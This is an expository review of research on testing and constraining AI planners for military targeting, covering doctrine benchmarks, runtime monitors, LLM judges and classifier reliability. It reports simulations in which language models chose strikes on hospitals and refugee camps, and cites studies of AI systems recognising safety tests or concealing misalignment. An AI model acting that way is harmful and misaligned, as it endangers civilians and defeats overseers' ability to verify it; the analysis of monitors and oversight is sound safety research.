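*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know US military doctrine. The team took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training document on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the clauses into multiple-choice questions with three options each, and people checked the answers against the sources. The team then put the final 519 questions, in 12 categories, to 21 models without prompting them to reason step by step.

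The published scores range from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. Refusals were rare, at most 1.7 per cent for any model, but some were on questions about when a unit may fire, where words such as "engage" seem to have triggered general safety filters. The models were better at picking out facts stated in a scenario than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty.

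The sample questions show how limited the test is. In one, the model must identify the main constraint on an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The right answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it by recognising those rules, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Another question concerns an official's duties over a senior officer's financial disclosure, which has little to do with combat.

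Johns and colleagues say that a high score shows competence on structured questions, "not … readiness for autonomous use". The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher, but these questions mainly measure knowledge of doctrine.

A planner must also stay within the limits of the machine it controls. *ARC* (2026) reports results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind robotics test unrelated to the US military programme of the same name. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each violated constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when a task combined a robot's limitations, physics and images.

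### What they do in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let models choose actions instead of answers. Each simulation began with an air crisis among six unnamed nations, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation could choose three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

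| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six nations could take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252. If they took all 252, about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA-3.1's actions and 0.4 per cent of Gemini-2.5's were strikes on civilians. Over a whole war, even these low rates led to at least one attack on civilians in many simulations.

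GPT-4o tied for the best score on doctrine in ARMOR 2025, yet in the other study it chose to strike a civilian target in about a third of its simulated wars. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, but it suggests that a high score on doctrine doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

The choices also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties based on past conflicts, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test made of separate questions could not have detected this trend.

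Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which every second option is a strike may have encouraged aggression, that the casualty figures are approximate, and that the experiment had no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, which is quite different from planning a drone's route. Because the menu labelled every target, a module with a list of five forbidden strikes would have stopped all the attacks on civilian targets. The dual-use strikes would have been much harder to screen, because their legality depends on circumstances such as the expected civilian harm.

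### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to develop a more systematic test. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to find ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The approach is modelled on the technology readiness level, a scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. The programme does not build weapons or planners.

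DARPA (2024) announced in December that seven contractors were trying different approaches. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The plan has two year-long phases with numerical targets. A benchmark should be able to score 80 per cent of the scenarios and systems presented to it by the end of the first phase, and 95 per cent in the second. Its scores should also stay consistent when testers change a scenario slightly, in 68 per cent of trials at first and 95 per cent later. These targets concern the quality of the benchmark, so meeting them would not make any weapon safe.

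DARPA also wants testers to see some of the steps between a system's inputs and its decision, and expects that future systems may have to expose them. A planner built from separate parts for detection, reasoning and action can expose these steps fairly easily. A single neural network that goes straight from sensor data to commands may have no intermediate steps a tester could interpret.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from a DARPA-funded team that includes Kitware, one of the seven contractors. It breaks five principles of responsible AI down into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Each measurement gets a difficulty from 0 to 100, set by the easiest of the conditions that affect it. If the rain rates 20 and the fog rates 30, for example, a success counts only as 20.

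The system reports a score and a confidence, which is the share of checks passed. In the team's worked example, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. Its score is the lowest of these, 30, and its confidence is 100 per cent. In a second run it fails the easiest check. Its score rises to 50, because only passed checks count towards it, while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. It's important to read both numbers, because someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the second run went better.

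Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment and marked it, in 215 configurations with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The quadcopter classified bystanders and enemy vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy configurations, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Measuring only task performance would have missed this failure. It looks like a bounding module could prevent it, since the drone usually recognised the bystanders and the module could block it from marking anything close to them.

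Combining several measurements into one number requires a judgement about their relative importance. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much this can matter. They work at the University of New South Wales, another of the contractors, and the US Department of Defense partly funded the study. In their invented example, an autonomous weapon scores 15 for protecting its own forces and 4 for proportionality in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in another. If w is the weight on force protection, the totals are

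first scenario: 15w + 4(1 − w)

second scenario: 8w + 10(1 − w).

With weights calculated only from how much the simulated results varied, w is 0.54 and the first scenario scores as more suitable for the weapon, 9.94 to 8.92. A method that also uses an expert's expectations gives a w of 0.07, and the second scenario scores higher, 9.86 to 4.77. The order reverses at a w of about 0.46. A single readiness score would therefore depend on a choice of weights that simulations cannot determine.

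### The reply from the bounding school

Engineers who favour bounding modules can welcome this testing and still deny that it provides what a certifier needs. A planner that answers test questions well may not act well, as the two sets of results for GPT-4o suggest. Training can make violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, whereas the proofs for safety filters and shields cover every command from any planner, as long as their assumptions hold.

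The statistics of testing also support this reply. If a planner completes n independent trials without a violation, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its violation rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 519 randomly chosen questions would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in 170. Showing that a planner proposes an unlawful attack less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials. Testers would have to repeat the trials if the planner were retrained. Kolt and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems recognised safety tests or concealed their misalignment, and in such cases even very many trials could mislead.

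Defenders of trained planners can answer that a module's guarantee also does not cover harms that nobody encoded. In the convoy example, a module that works perfectly still lets the drone destroy the bridge the ambulances use, and only a planner with a better goal would choose to wait. Even an imperfect tendency to obey the law is useful there, because nothing else would stop the strike.

Johns and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Developers could train a small language model to check a larger planner's outputs against military doctrine and send doubtful cases to a person. This checker could apply rules that are too general for a shield. But its judgements would also come from training, so it would lack the shield's guarantee.

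## Which engagement rules can a monitor enforce?

A shield can guarantee compliance only with rules that can be stated exactly and upheld by controlling the planner's actions. Many rules of engagement fail one or both conditions. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce on programs that handle files and payments, and most of their results also apply to weapons.

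### What refusing an action can achieve

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce at most safety properties, the rules whose every violation occurs at a definite point and cannot be undone afterwards. In symbols, if a trace σ breaks the rule and σ[..i] stands for its first i steps, then

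there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also breaks the rule.

"Never release a weapon after a stop order" is a safety property. The monitor needs two states, one for before the order and one for after it, and it blocks every release in the second. "Every enemy who surrenders must eventually receive medical care" is not a safety property, because care could still arrive after any delay, so the rule is never definitely broken.

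A monitor cannot enforce an order not to reveal a friendly patrol's position, for another reason. Whether a drone's flight path reveals the position depends on how the drone would have flown if the patrol had been somewhere else, and the monitor can check only the flight that took place.

An aircraft can't halt as a program can, but this makes little difference to the theory. Schneider notes that letting a monitor block one step and allow another attempt does not make more rules enforceable. He also points out that a monitor for a strict rule enforces any looser rule that follows from it. Enforcing a ban on all attacks, for example, would enforce every prohibition in the law of targeting. The practical question is how many permitted attacks a stricter rule would also block.

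*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and insert them later. Suppose every strike order must have a matching target record, and a planner may send the two messages in either order. When the strike order comes first, a monitor that can only pass or refuse must either pass an order whose record may never follow or block a planner that may have been about to comply. A monitor that can hold actions back reports the order as accepted, keeps it, and sends both messages once the record arrives.

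A monitor can hold back a message until the target record arrives, but it can't do the same with a bomb, because the convoy may have reached the hospital by then. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to carry out an action whose result depends on the outside world, or one that would have a different effect if it happened later. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves the corresponding result for AI agents that use software tools. A gate that must decide before an irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, even if it may substitute a different action. The simplest remedy is to rewrite the rule so that the record has to come first. This makes the rule a safety property, and the only drawback is that planners must send the messages in a fixed order.

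### Clocks, enemies and missiles in flight

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish between events that a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an event the monitor could have prevented.

One of their examples forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The combat equivalent would be a ban on firing for ten minutes after a ceasefire signal, which the monitor can enforce by blocking every attempt to fire until the time is up. Their other example requires a delivery within three time units of a request, much as an order might require a report within ten minutes of each strike. This rule is also a safety property, because nothing that happens after a missed deadline can undo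 the violation. But the monitor can't enforce it, because the violation occurs when ten minutes pass without a report, and the monitor can't keep time from passing.

A monitor can also observe but not prevent what the enemy and civilians do. It cannot enforce "never be within 2 km of an airliner" just by refusing the agent's actions, because the airliner may fly towards the drone. A rule that no civilian may be inside the blast area at impact has the same problem, because a bus can arrive while the missile is in flight. The monitor can enforce "do not release if the sensors show a civilian inside the blast area", but this is a weaker rule.

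These limits apply to monitors that can only block actions. The shield described earlier enforced a deadline for leaving a restricted zone because it could steer the drone and keep it from flying too far in. A module that controls movement can often meet a deadline by acting early, if its designers have made strong enough assumptions about what the enemy and the weather can do. It could not meet the deadline for the strike report unless it could write the report itself.

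### The sample rules as formulas

To check a rule automatically, someone has to write it as a formula. Let □ mean "at every moment of the mission", and let release(w, g) mean that the planner asks to release weapon w at target g. A basic rule for attacks might be

□ [ release(w, g) → authorised(w, g) AND g is in A AND c(g) ≥ 0.95 AND dist(g, s) > r(w) for every s in P ].

Here A is the permitted zone, c(g) is the classifier's confidence that g is a lawful target, P is the list of protected sites, and r(w) is the weapon's damage radius. The arrow means the conditions on the right must hold whenever the planner requests a release.

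"Authorised" has its own formula, which refers to the past. It is true if a commander approved the attack earlier and nobody has revoked the approval since. To track this, the monitor needs only one stored value per target, which an approval sets and a revocation clears.

Suppose the hospital in the convoy case is 1,500 feet from the convoy and every other condition holds. In Arkin's simulation, the 500-pound bomb endangers people within 2,000 feet, so the formula blocks it. The formula allows a Hellfire missile, which endangers people within 20 feet. It does not protect the taxi, because the taxi is not a site on the list. Adding "and no civilian vehicle within r(w)" would protect the taxi, but only if the sensors can recognise it as a civilian vehicle.

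The four sample rules of engagement from the start can also be written this way.

| Sample rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Zone limit | □ [ dist(aircraft, closed area) ≥ 5 km ] |
| Positive identification | □ [ release(w, g) → visual(g) AND (thermal(g) OR flightpath(g)) ] |
| Protected site | □ [ release(w, g) → g is not in P ] |
| Self-defence | adds "OR attack imminent" to rules that allow the exception, and requires force(w) ≤ the force that the defence needs |

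The protected-site formula here follows the wording of the sample rule, which forbids attacking a hospital. It would allow an attack on a truck parked next to one, but the basic rule above would forbid it because that rule includes a damage radius. Both are reasonable readings of "protect hospitals", and whoever writes the formula has to choose between them.

The self-defence rule is a permission, which a unit does not violate by holding fire, so only its cap on force needs a separate formula. The rest of the rule adds exceptions to the other rules. The zone limit, for example, becomes □ [ dist(aircraft, closed area) ≥ 5 km OR attack imminent ]. The distance is as easy to check as before, but the zone limit is now only as reliable as the judgement that an attack is imminent.

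Schneider warns of a related gap between a formula and the rule it is meant to express. A ban on sending messages works only if "send" in the formula covers every way a message can leave the system, however obscure. Likewise, "release" would have to cover a drone that rams its target, a laser that marks the target for another aircraft's bomb, and a message that gives an artillery unit the target's coordinates.

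### Four classes of rule

Engagement rules fall into four classes according to what a monitor would need in order to enforce them.

**Rules checkable from the trace** depend only on recorded events and measurements. They include zone limits, time windows, caps on the number of attacks and requirements for prior approval. If the measurements are right and the monitor controls the relevant actions, it can enforce these rules on any planner.

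**Rules with a disputed predicate** have the same logical form, but one of their terms has no agreed test. "Do not fire unless the target has shown hostile intent" is easy to write as a formula, but two experienced officers can watch the same car approach a checkpoint and disagree about whether its driver has shown hostile intent. The monitor can apply the rule perfectly once somebody makes that judgment, so its guarantee is conditional on the judgment.

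Rule-writers can replace a term like "hostile" with something measurable. They might count a vehicle as hostile if it has fired, or if it has ignored two warnings and come within 100 metres. This makes the monitor predictable, but it also changes the rule. The new test would count a driver with failed brakes as hostile and miss a bomber who stopped at the second warning. Kekatos and colleagues allow four verdicts instead of two, so that a component's uncertain output cannot produce a definite refusal, but someone still has to decide what the weapon does when the verdict is uncertain.

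**Duties to act** require the planner to do something, such as warn civilians, report a strike or collect the wounded. A monitor can't make the planner do these things by refusing actions. But many duties in the law of targeting are linked to an attack, and rule-writers can turn them into conditions for that attack. "Warn civilians where circumstances permit" becomes "do not release unless a warning has gone out or an officer has recorded why it could not", which the monitor can check from the trace. A duty that stands alone, such as caring for prisoners, can't be converted this way. The monitor could perform some duties itself, such as playing a recorded warning, if it has the equipment.

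**Rules about expected value or purpose** depend on facts outside the trace. Proportionality in law depends on the harm the attacker expected, so a lawful attack and an unlawful one can leave identical traces. If commanders have to enter their estimates beforehand, a monitor can compare each number with a limit, as Arkin's governor did with its damage table. But it can't determine whether the estimate was honest or whether the limit allowed excessive harm.

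Whether a deception counts as perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust in the protections of the law, depends on its purpose. Dummy tanks and false radio traffic are lawful ruses, but pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime. Kekatos and colleagues' module can't establish intent, so it blocks an aircraft from carrying ammunition under a medical emblem for any reason. This is a sensible use of Schneider's point about stricter rules, because carrying weapons under the emblem is improper whatever the motive, and the stricter rule therefore forbids almost nothing that the law permits.

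Proportionality is harder to replace with a simpler rule. A ban on any attack expected to kill a civilian would prevent disproportionate attacks, as far as the estimates are sound, but it would also forbid many lawful attacks. Some governments might accept that for an autonomous weapon, since they already set limits stricter than the law requires for other reasons.

### Ten rules for a checkpoint

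Real rules of engagement are mostly secret, but Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) wrote a set for a simulated military checkpoint and published it in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. In the simulation, a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and robots around four gates. The rules fall into the following groups.

| Rule | Class | What a monitor would need |
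|---|---|---|
| 1. No lethal or violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent | disputed predicate | a test for hostile intent |
| 2. Identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating | trace | a record that identification came first |
| 3. Attempt de-escalation before containment or force | trace | a list of acts that count as an attempt |
| 4. Keep a standoff distance until identity and intent are verified | disputed predicate | a distance and a test for intent |
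| 5. Operators cannot override safety or engagement rules | trace | no input that bypasses the monitor |
| 6. No pursuit outside the perimeter without authorisation | trace | positions and a record of approvals |
| 7. Stay out of restricted zones unless a verified threat is present | disputed predicate | a map and a test for threats |
| 8. Only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | disputed predicate | a threshold for suspicion |
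| 9. Current sensor data must justify any harmful action | disputed predicate | timestamps and a standard of justification |
| 10. Default to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous | disputed predicate and duty to act | a test for ambiguity and a way to start monitoring |

A monitor can check only four of the ten rules from the trace. One of those, rule 3, is a duty that its writers had already turned into a condition on using force. The other six depend on someone's judgement of intent, threat, suspicion or justification. Rule 4 has a further problem, because even if a monitor stops a robot from approaching a car, the car can still approach the robot.

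Some of the six rules are easier to enforce than they look. Rule 8 requires caution whenever there is doubt, so a monitor could enforce it by assuming that noncombatants are present until a person confirms otherwise, though this would cause some delay. The list is simpler than a real set of rules would be, since it doesn't cover proportionality, perfidy or self-defence.

Solanki and colleagues stored these rules as sentences rather than formulas, along with ten rules on workflow and ten on what each machine can do. When a command arrives, a retrieval program scores every rule by how closely it resembles the command's wording and gives the planner the top three. The planner then writes a plan, and a judge, which is the same language model with different instructions, checks it before anything moves.

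The retrieval score includes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. One test command is "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate." It shares two of 17 distinct words with the workflow for unknown vehicles, for a score of 0.12, and only "is", out of 22, with the rule against lethal force, for a score of 0.05. In the worked example of this alert, the program retrieved the workflow and rules 2 and 7, but not rule 1. The omission mattered little here because the workflow tells the planner to escalate only if it confirms a threat. But a planner given three rules out of 30 may never receive the one that matters, and a judge given the same three would lack it too. A monitor built from formulas avoids this problem because it checks every rule every time.

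The team tested four small open models on ten commands each. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, averaging 4.17 seconds per response. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80 per cent according to the judge, but on 70 per cent under a strict check of the rules and required actions. Qwen-2.5-7B was the slowest, at 6.79 seconds, and scored zero in three of the five command categories, including the one that tested a request to break a rule.

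That request was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately." It conflicts with a workflow rule that at least one asset must stay at each gate. Some models sent several assets to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. The strict check counted this as a failure, but Solanki and colleagues say that the judge could still accept it if the aim of monitoring the site was met. Enforcing this rule requires no judgement. A program that counts the assets at each gate and refuses any move that would leave a gate with none would have caught every case.

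Gemma-2B's perfect score on ten commands is also limited evidence. Even if the commands were a random sample of real ones, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). All the tests were in simulation, without sensor noise or an enemy trying to mislead the planner.

### Why a language model as judge gives no formal guarantee

The proof for a shield covers every possible command, because the shield is a small program whose behaviour follows from its definition. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that reads a plan and answers "compliant" or "not compliant". Its answer comes from billions of learned numbers and may change if someone rewords the plan without changing its meaning. Engineers can measure how often the model is wrong on a set of examples, but they can't prove from its design that it will judge the next plan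 correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise describes verification assisted by language models as scalable but lacking formal soundness.

We can then make only a statistical claim about how well the rule is enforced. Suppose a judge passes 2 per cent of forbidden attacks and blocks 5 per cent of permitted ones. If a planner proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are forbidden, the judge will on average let one forbidden attack through and block about 48 permitted ones. A stricter threshold would let fewer forbidden attacks through but block more permitted ones.

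Ray shows that the available information limits this trade-off. Each rate of false passes has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and no better prompt or larger panel of judges can reduce it further. If the video doesn't show whether the driver is armed, asking ten models about it won't settle the question, but adding a second camera might.

Engineers can use labelled examples of violations to set the judge's threshold so that the average chance of a false pass stays within a chosen limit. To guarantee a limit of 1 per cent by the standard method, they need at least 99 such examples. With fewer, they can guarantee it only by blocking everything. The guarantee also requires violations in the field to resemble the examples. They may not if an enemy learns how to disguise a target, or if the planner responds to the judge's refusals with different proposals.

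A language model can still be useful for rules with disputed predicates, which have no exact test. It might assess hostile intent and pass its answer to a conventional monitor, which would enforce the other conditions exactly and send doubtful cases to a person. The guarantee would cover the monitor's logic but not the model's answer. For a rule such as the one on gates, replacing a simple count with a model's output makes the system less reliable with no benefit.

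### Making orders readable by machines

Someone has to translate orders written for people into a form that a monitor can use. Missile defence was an early candidate for this, because interceptors must launch within minutes. Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, proposed a design in which computers would do all the checking and people could only override the result. Sanders was a student, and the design had no operational test.

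The Naval Postgraduate School's longer project, which grew out of its work on underwater vehicles, represents a whole mission as a graph of goals. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) gives each goal three possible exits. The vehicle takes one if it succeeds, another if it fails beyond recovery, and the third if continuing would violate a constraint. The separate exit for constraints matters because the right response to a constraint is often different from the right response to failure. A vehicle that fails to find its target might go home, while one that finds a target beside a hospital might have to consult its commander.

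The team stores the graph in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, vehicles and constraints that software can reason about. The software relies mainly on two relations. "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a goal, and "canIdentify" means that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to violate a constraint. From these the software can prove that the assigned vehicles are capable of the mission, that no path through the graph breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might achieve the goals.

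The proofs are about the graph, and Brutzman and colleagues leave both the meaning of each constraint and the conditions that signal a violation outside the model. The project's earlier report, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), describes a case in which an enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. A robot swarm that reacts at once attacks the ship and commits a war crime. If a designer has declared that the swarm "canIdentify" hospital ships, the proof that the model complies still holds while the swarm attacks. The report's solution is to require a person to confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. A monitor can check the trace for that confirmation and authorisation, and the person has a chance to notice the deception.

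The choice of logic can also lead to unexpected inferences. In the ontology language, a fact missing from the records may still be true. If a rule states that every lethal goal has an authorising officer and an order names none, the software may infer that an unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. It may also infer that two names refer to the same person, which would defeat a rule requiring two approvals. The team has been exploring a different checking language to avoid such results.

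### Exceptions and conflicts

Orders are full of exceptions, and a language called SLEEC (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules) makes them explicit. Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) developed it for civil robots in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*. Each "unless" in a SLEEC rule overrides what comes before it. One rule, in essence, requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. Above that temperature there is probably a fire, so the drone may film without restriction.

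A combat rule in the same style might be

when BorderNear then TurnBack within 5 seconds unless attackImminent.

The language also has an "otherwise" for when the response doesn't happen in time. For example, if a drone can't sound a warning within ten seconds, the rule might require it to alert an operator.

Translating rules of engagement into a mathematical model may be most useful for finding conflicts before a mission. Suppose one rule requires an aircraft to turn away within three seconds of a missile warning, and another forbids it to turn for two minutes after it enters a safe corridor. Each rule is sensible alone, but if a missile warning comes one minute into the corridor, no action satisfies both. Getir Yaman and colleagues' software translates the rules into a model of events and time, then automatically searches it for such conflicts and for redundant rules. People still have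 to decide which of the conflicting rules should take priority.

Ranking conflicting rules by priority doesn't always keep the higher-priority rule from being broken. Solanki and colleagues' checkpoint rules give high priority to keeping at least one asset at each gate at all times, and medium priority to having a machine with a low battery return to base or be replaced. If the only drone at the south gate runs low and no replacement is available, the ranking requires it to stay until its battery dies, which leaves the gate uncovered anyway. A better rule would require the search for a replacement to start earlier.

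Language models can now do some of the translation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one model to draft formal policies from written documents and a critic to find faults in them. On a medical benchmark, the policies covered substantially more of the written rules than an earlier hand-coded version. *Soteria* (2026) has a model draft the conditions for using each software tool, validates them, and blocks any call that breaks them. Its examples are airline cancellations and retail returns.

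Using a language model this way is safer than using one as a judge, because people can inspect the formulas before the mission and the monitor then applies them the same way every time. But formal checks can show only that the formulas are consistent, not that they express what the commander meant. If a model translates "protect hospitals" as a ban on attacking them, but the commander also meant to rule out damage from nearby strikes, the formula will still pass every later check. A military lawyer would have to compare the formulas with the order, ideally by trying them on cases such as the convoy.

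### A theorem about undecidable cases

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that computers cannot reliably make some moral choices, even with all the facts. In their military example, terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving vehicles to cause crashes. A drone lands on a suspicious vehicle, reads its program and must use deadly force if, and only if, the program is malicious. No algorithm can get every such case right, even though one choice is clearly right and the program contains everything needed to determine which.

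The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now take any program B with input y, and build a vehicle program that works like this:

1. It receives some input of length n.
2. It simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B has stopped by then, it causes a crash. Otherwise it drives on normally.

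The vehicle program always finishes quickly, but it has a crash-causing input if and only if program B eventually stops. A drone that could always tell malicious programs from harmless ones could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A bounding module has to determine whether one proposed action, in the current situation, satisfies a fixed list of conditions. A computer can check a distance, a clock and a counter within a known time. The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on the module, which doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input.

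The drone's task is also impossible only because it must correctly identify both permitted and forbidden actions. A module that refuses any action it can't establish is permitted will block some harmless ones, but failing to solve the puzzle won't lead it to allow a forbidden one. Inspectors of vehicle software can likewise reject any program that arrives without a proof of its safety. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of autonomous weapons supply such proofs in a form a computer can check. They also concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. Their more realistic worry is that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

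Undecidability matters to people who design languages for writing rules. Basin and colleagues prove that a program can determine whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can express it, but that no program can do this for every rule in some richer languages. Ray finds a similar boundary for rules that count. Some basic questions about a policy are undecidable if it has two counters that can go down as well as up, but decidable for a class of rules whose counters only rise. That class can express caps on the number of attacks and orders that withdraw permission.

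## Does the module know the facts that the rules depend on?

The module can apply a rule correctly and still allow a forbidden attack, because it relies on what the sensors and classifier report. Whether a truck carries soldiers or patients has a definite answer, unlike the question of hostile intent, but the module may have the wrong answer. Arkin avoided this problem in his simulations by assuming that the drone had identified everything correctly.

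### Base rates

Suppose a drone searches an area where 1 vehicle in 50 is a lawful target, and its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, both on targets and on everything else. Among 1,000 vehicles, the classifier would correctly label 19 of the 20 targets, but it would also label 49 of the other 980 vehicles as targets. Only 19 of the 68 vehicles labelled as targets, or about 28 per cent, would be lawful targets. A module that allowed fire on every vehicle with that label would follow its rule each time, yet nearly three in four of the attacks it allowed would be on vehicles that are not lawful targets.

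In general, let π be the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, s the chance that the classifier labels a target correctly, and f the chance that it labels something else as a target. Then

P(target, given the label) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Raising s from 0.95 to 1 would improve the result only from 28 to 29 per cent, because most of the error comes from civilian vehicles that the module falsely labels. For the label to be right 95 per cent of the time, f would have to fall to about 0.001, or one mistake in 980 civilian vehicles. By the rule of thumb given earlier for error-free trials, testers would have to run the module on about 2,900 civilian vehicles without a mistake to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

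The result also depends on where the drone flies. On a road where nine vehicles in ten are lawful targets, the same classifier's label would be right 99 per cent of the time. A commander can therefore make the labels more reliable by confining the weapon to a place with few civilians.

### What a certainty threshold requires

The basic attack rule in the previous section requires the classifier's confidence, c(g), to be at least 0.95. That condition is useful only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the vehicles scored at 0.95 are lawful targets. A neural network will produce a score between 0 and 1 whether or not it is calibrated.

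A score calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on images of which half showed targets. The odds of a target were even before it examined an image, so a score of 0.95 means that the image raises those odds by a factor of 19. Where only 1 vehicle in 50 is a target, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same image raises them to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 per cent. To reach a probability of 95 per cent there, the module would have to require a score of about 0.999.

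*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, meaning that the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Engineers can correct for it if they know the local mix. They may not know the mix in a war, and a column of refugees could change it within an hour.

A covariate shift, in which the images change, is harder to correct because the classifier's error rates may change too. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) imagine an armed force that buys a radar system for detecting small drones because it meets a required accuracy of 85 per cent. The manufacturer trained it only on data from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee manipulated the accuracy figure. During a hailstorm the system triggers too early, and the base is destroyed.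 They want manufacturers to register the design of their tests in advance, so that a buyer can find out which conditions an accuracy figure covers.

Ideally, the module would detect a drop in accuracy during the mission, when nobody can supply the right answers. However, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common type of method, which estimates a detector's performance from its own outputs, tends to overestimate that performance once conditions have shifted. A module that relied on such an estimate could keep accepting labels after they had become unreliable.

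A threshold can still catch cases where the classifier is unsure. In HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), surveillance software on a submarine can't determine whether a fishing boat is civilian or military, so it refers the decision to the operator. A heat map over the image shows that a harpoon has raised the military score. HENSOLDT makes sensors, and the scenario is a design sketch, not a trial. This kind of uncertainty is also easier to handle than a wrong label with a high confidence score, which would pass the threshold and never reach the operator.

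### Recent tests of target recognition

Much of the research on recognising vehicles by radar uses MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports about 98 per cent accuracy for the best version of its model, but warns that the result may not carry over to new data.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, shows one reason why the module may not know these facts. He blanked out the middle of each MSTAR radar image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the whole image it scored 99.1 per cent. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned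 to recognise vehicles.

Shaya then turned to ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes.

| Test on ATRNet-STAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New images from the training scenes | 96.8% |
| New scenes | 22.8% |
| New scenes, with the background removed in training and testing | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 2.5% |

Removing the background raised the network's score in new scenes, so the background had been causing errors there. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in new scenes, scoring 16.8 per cent.

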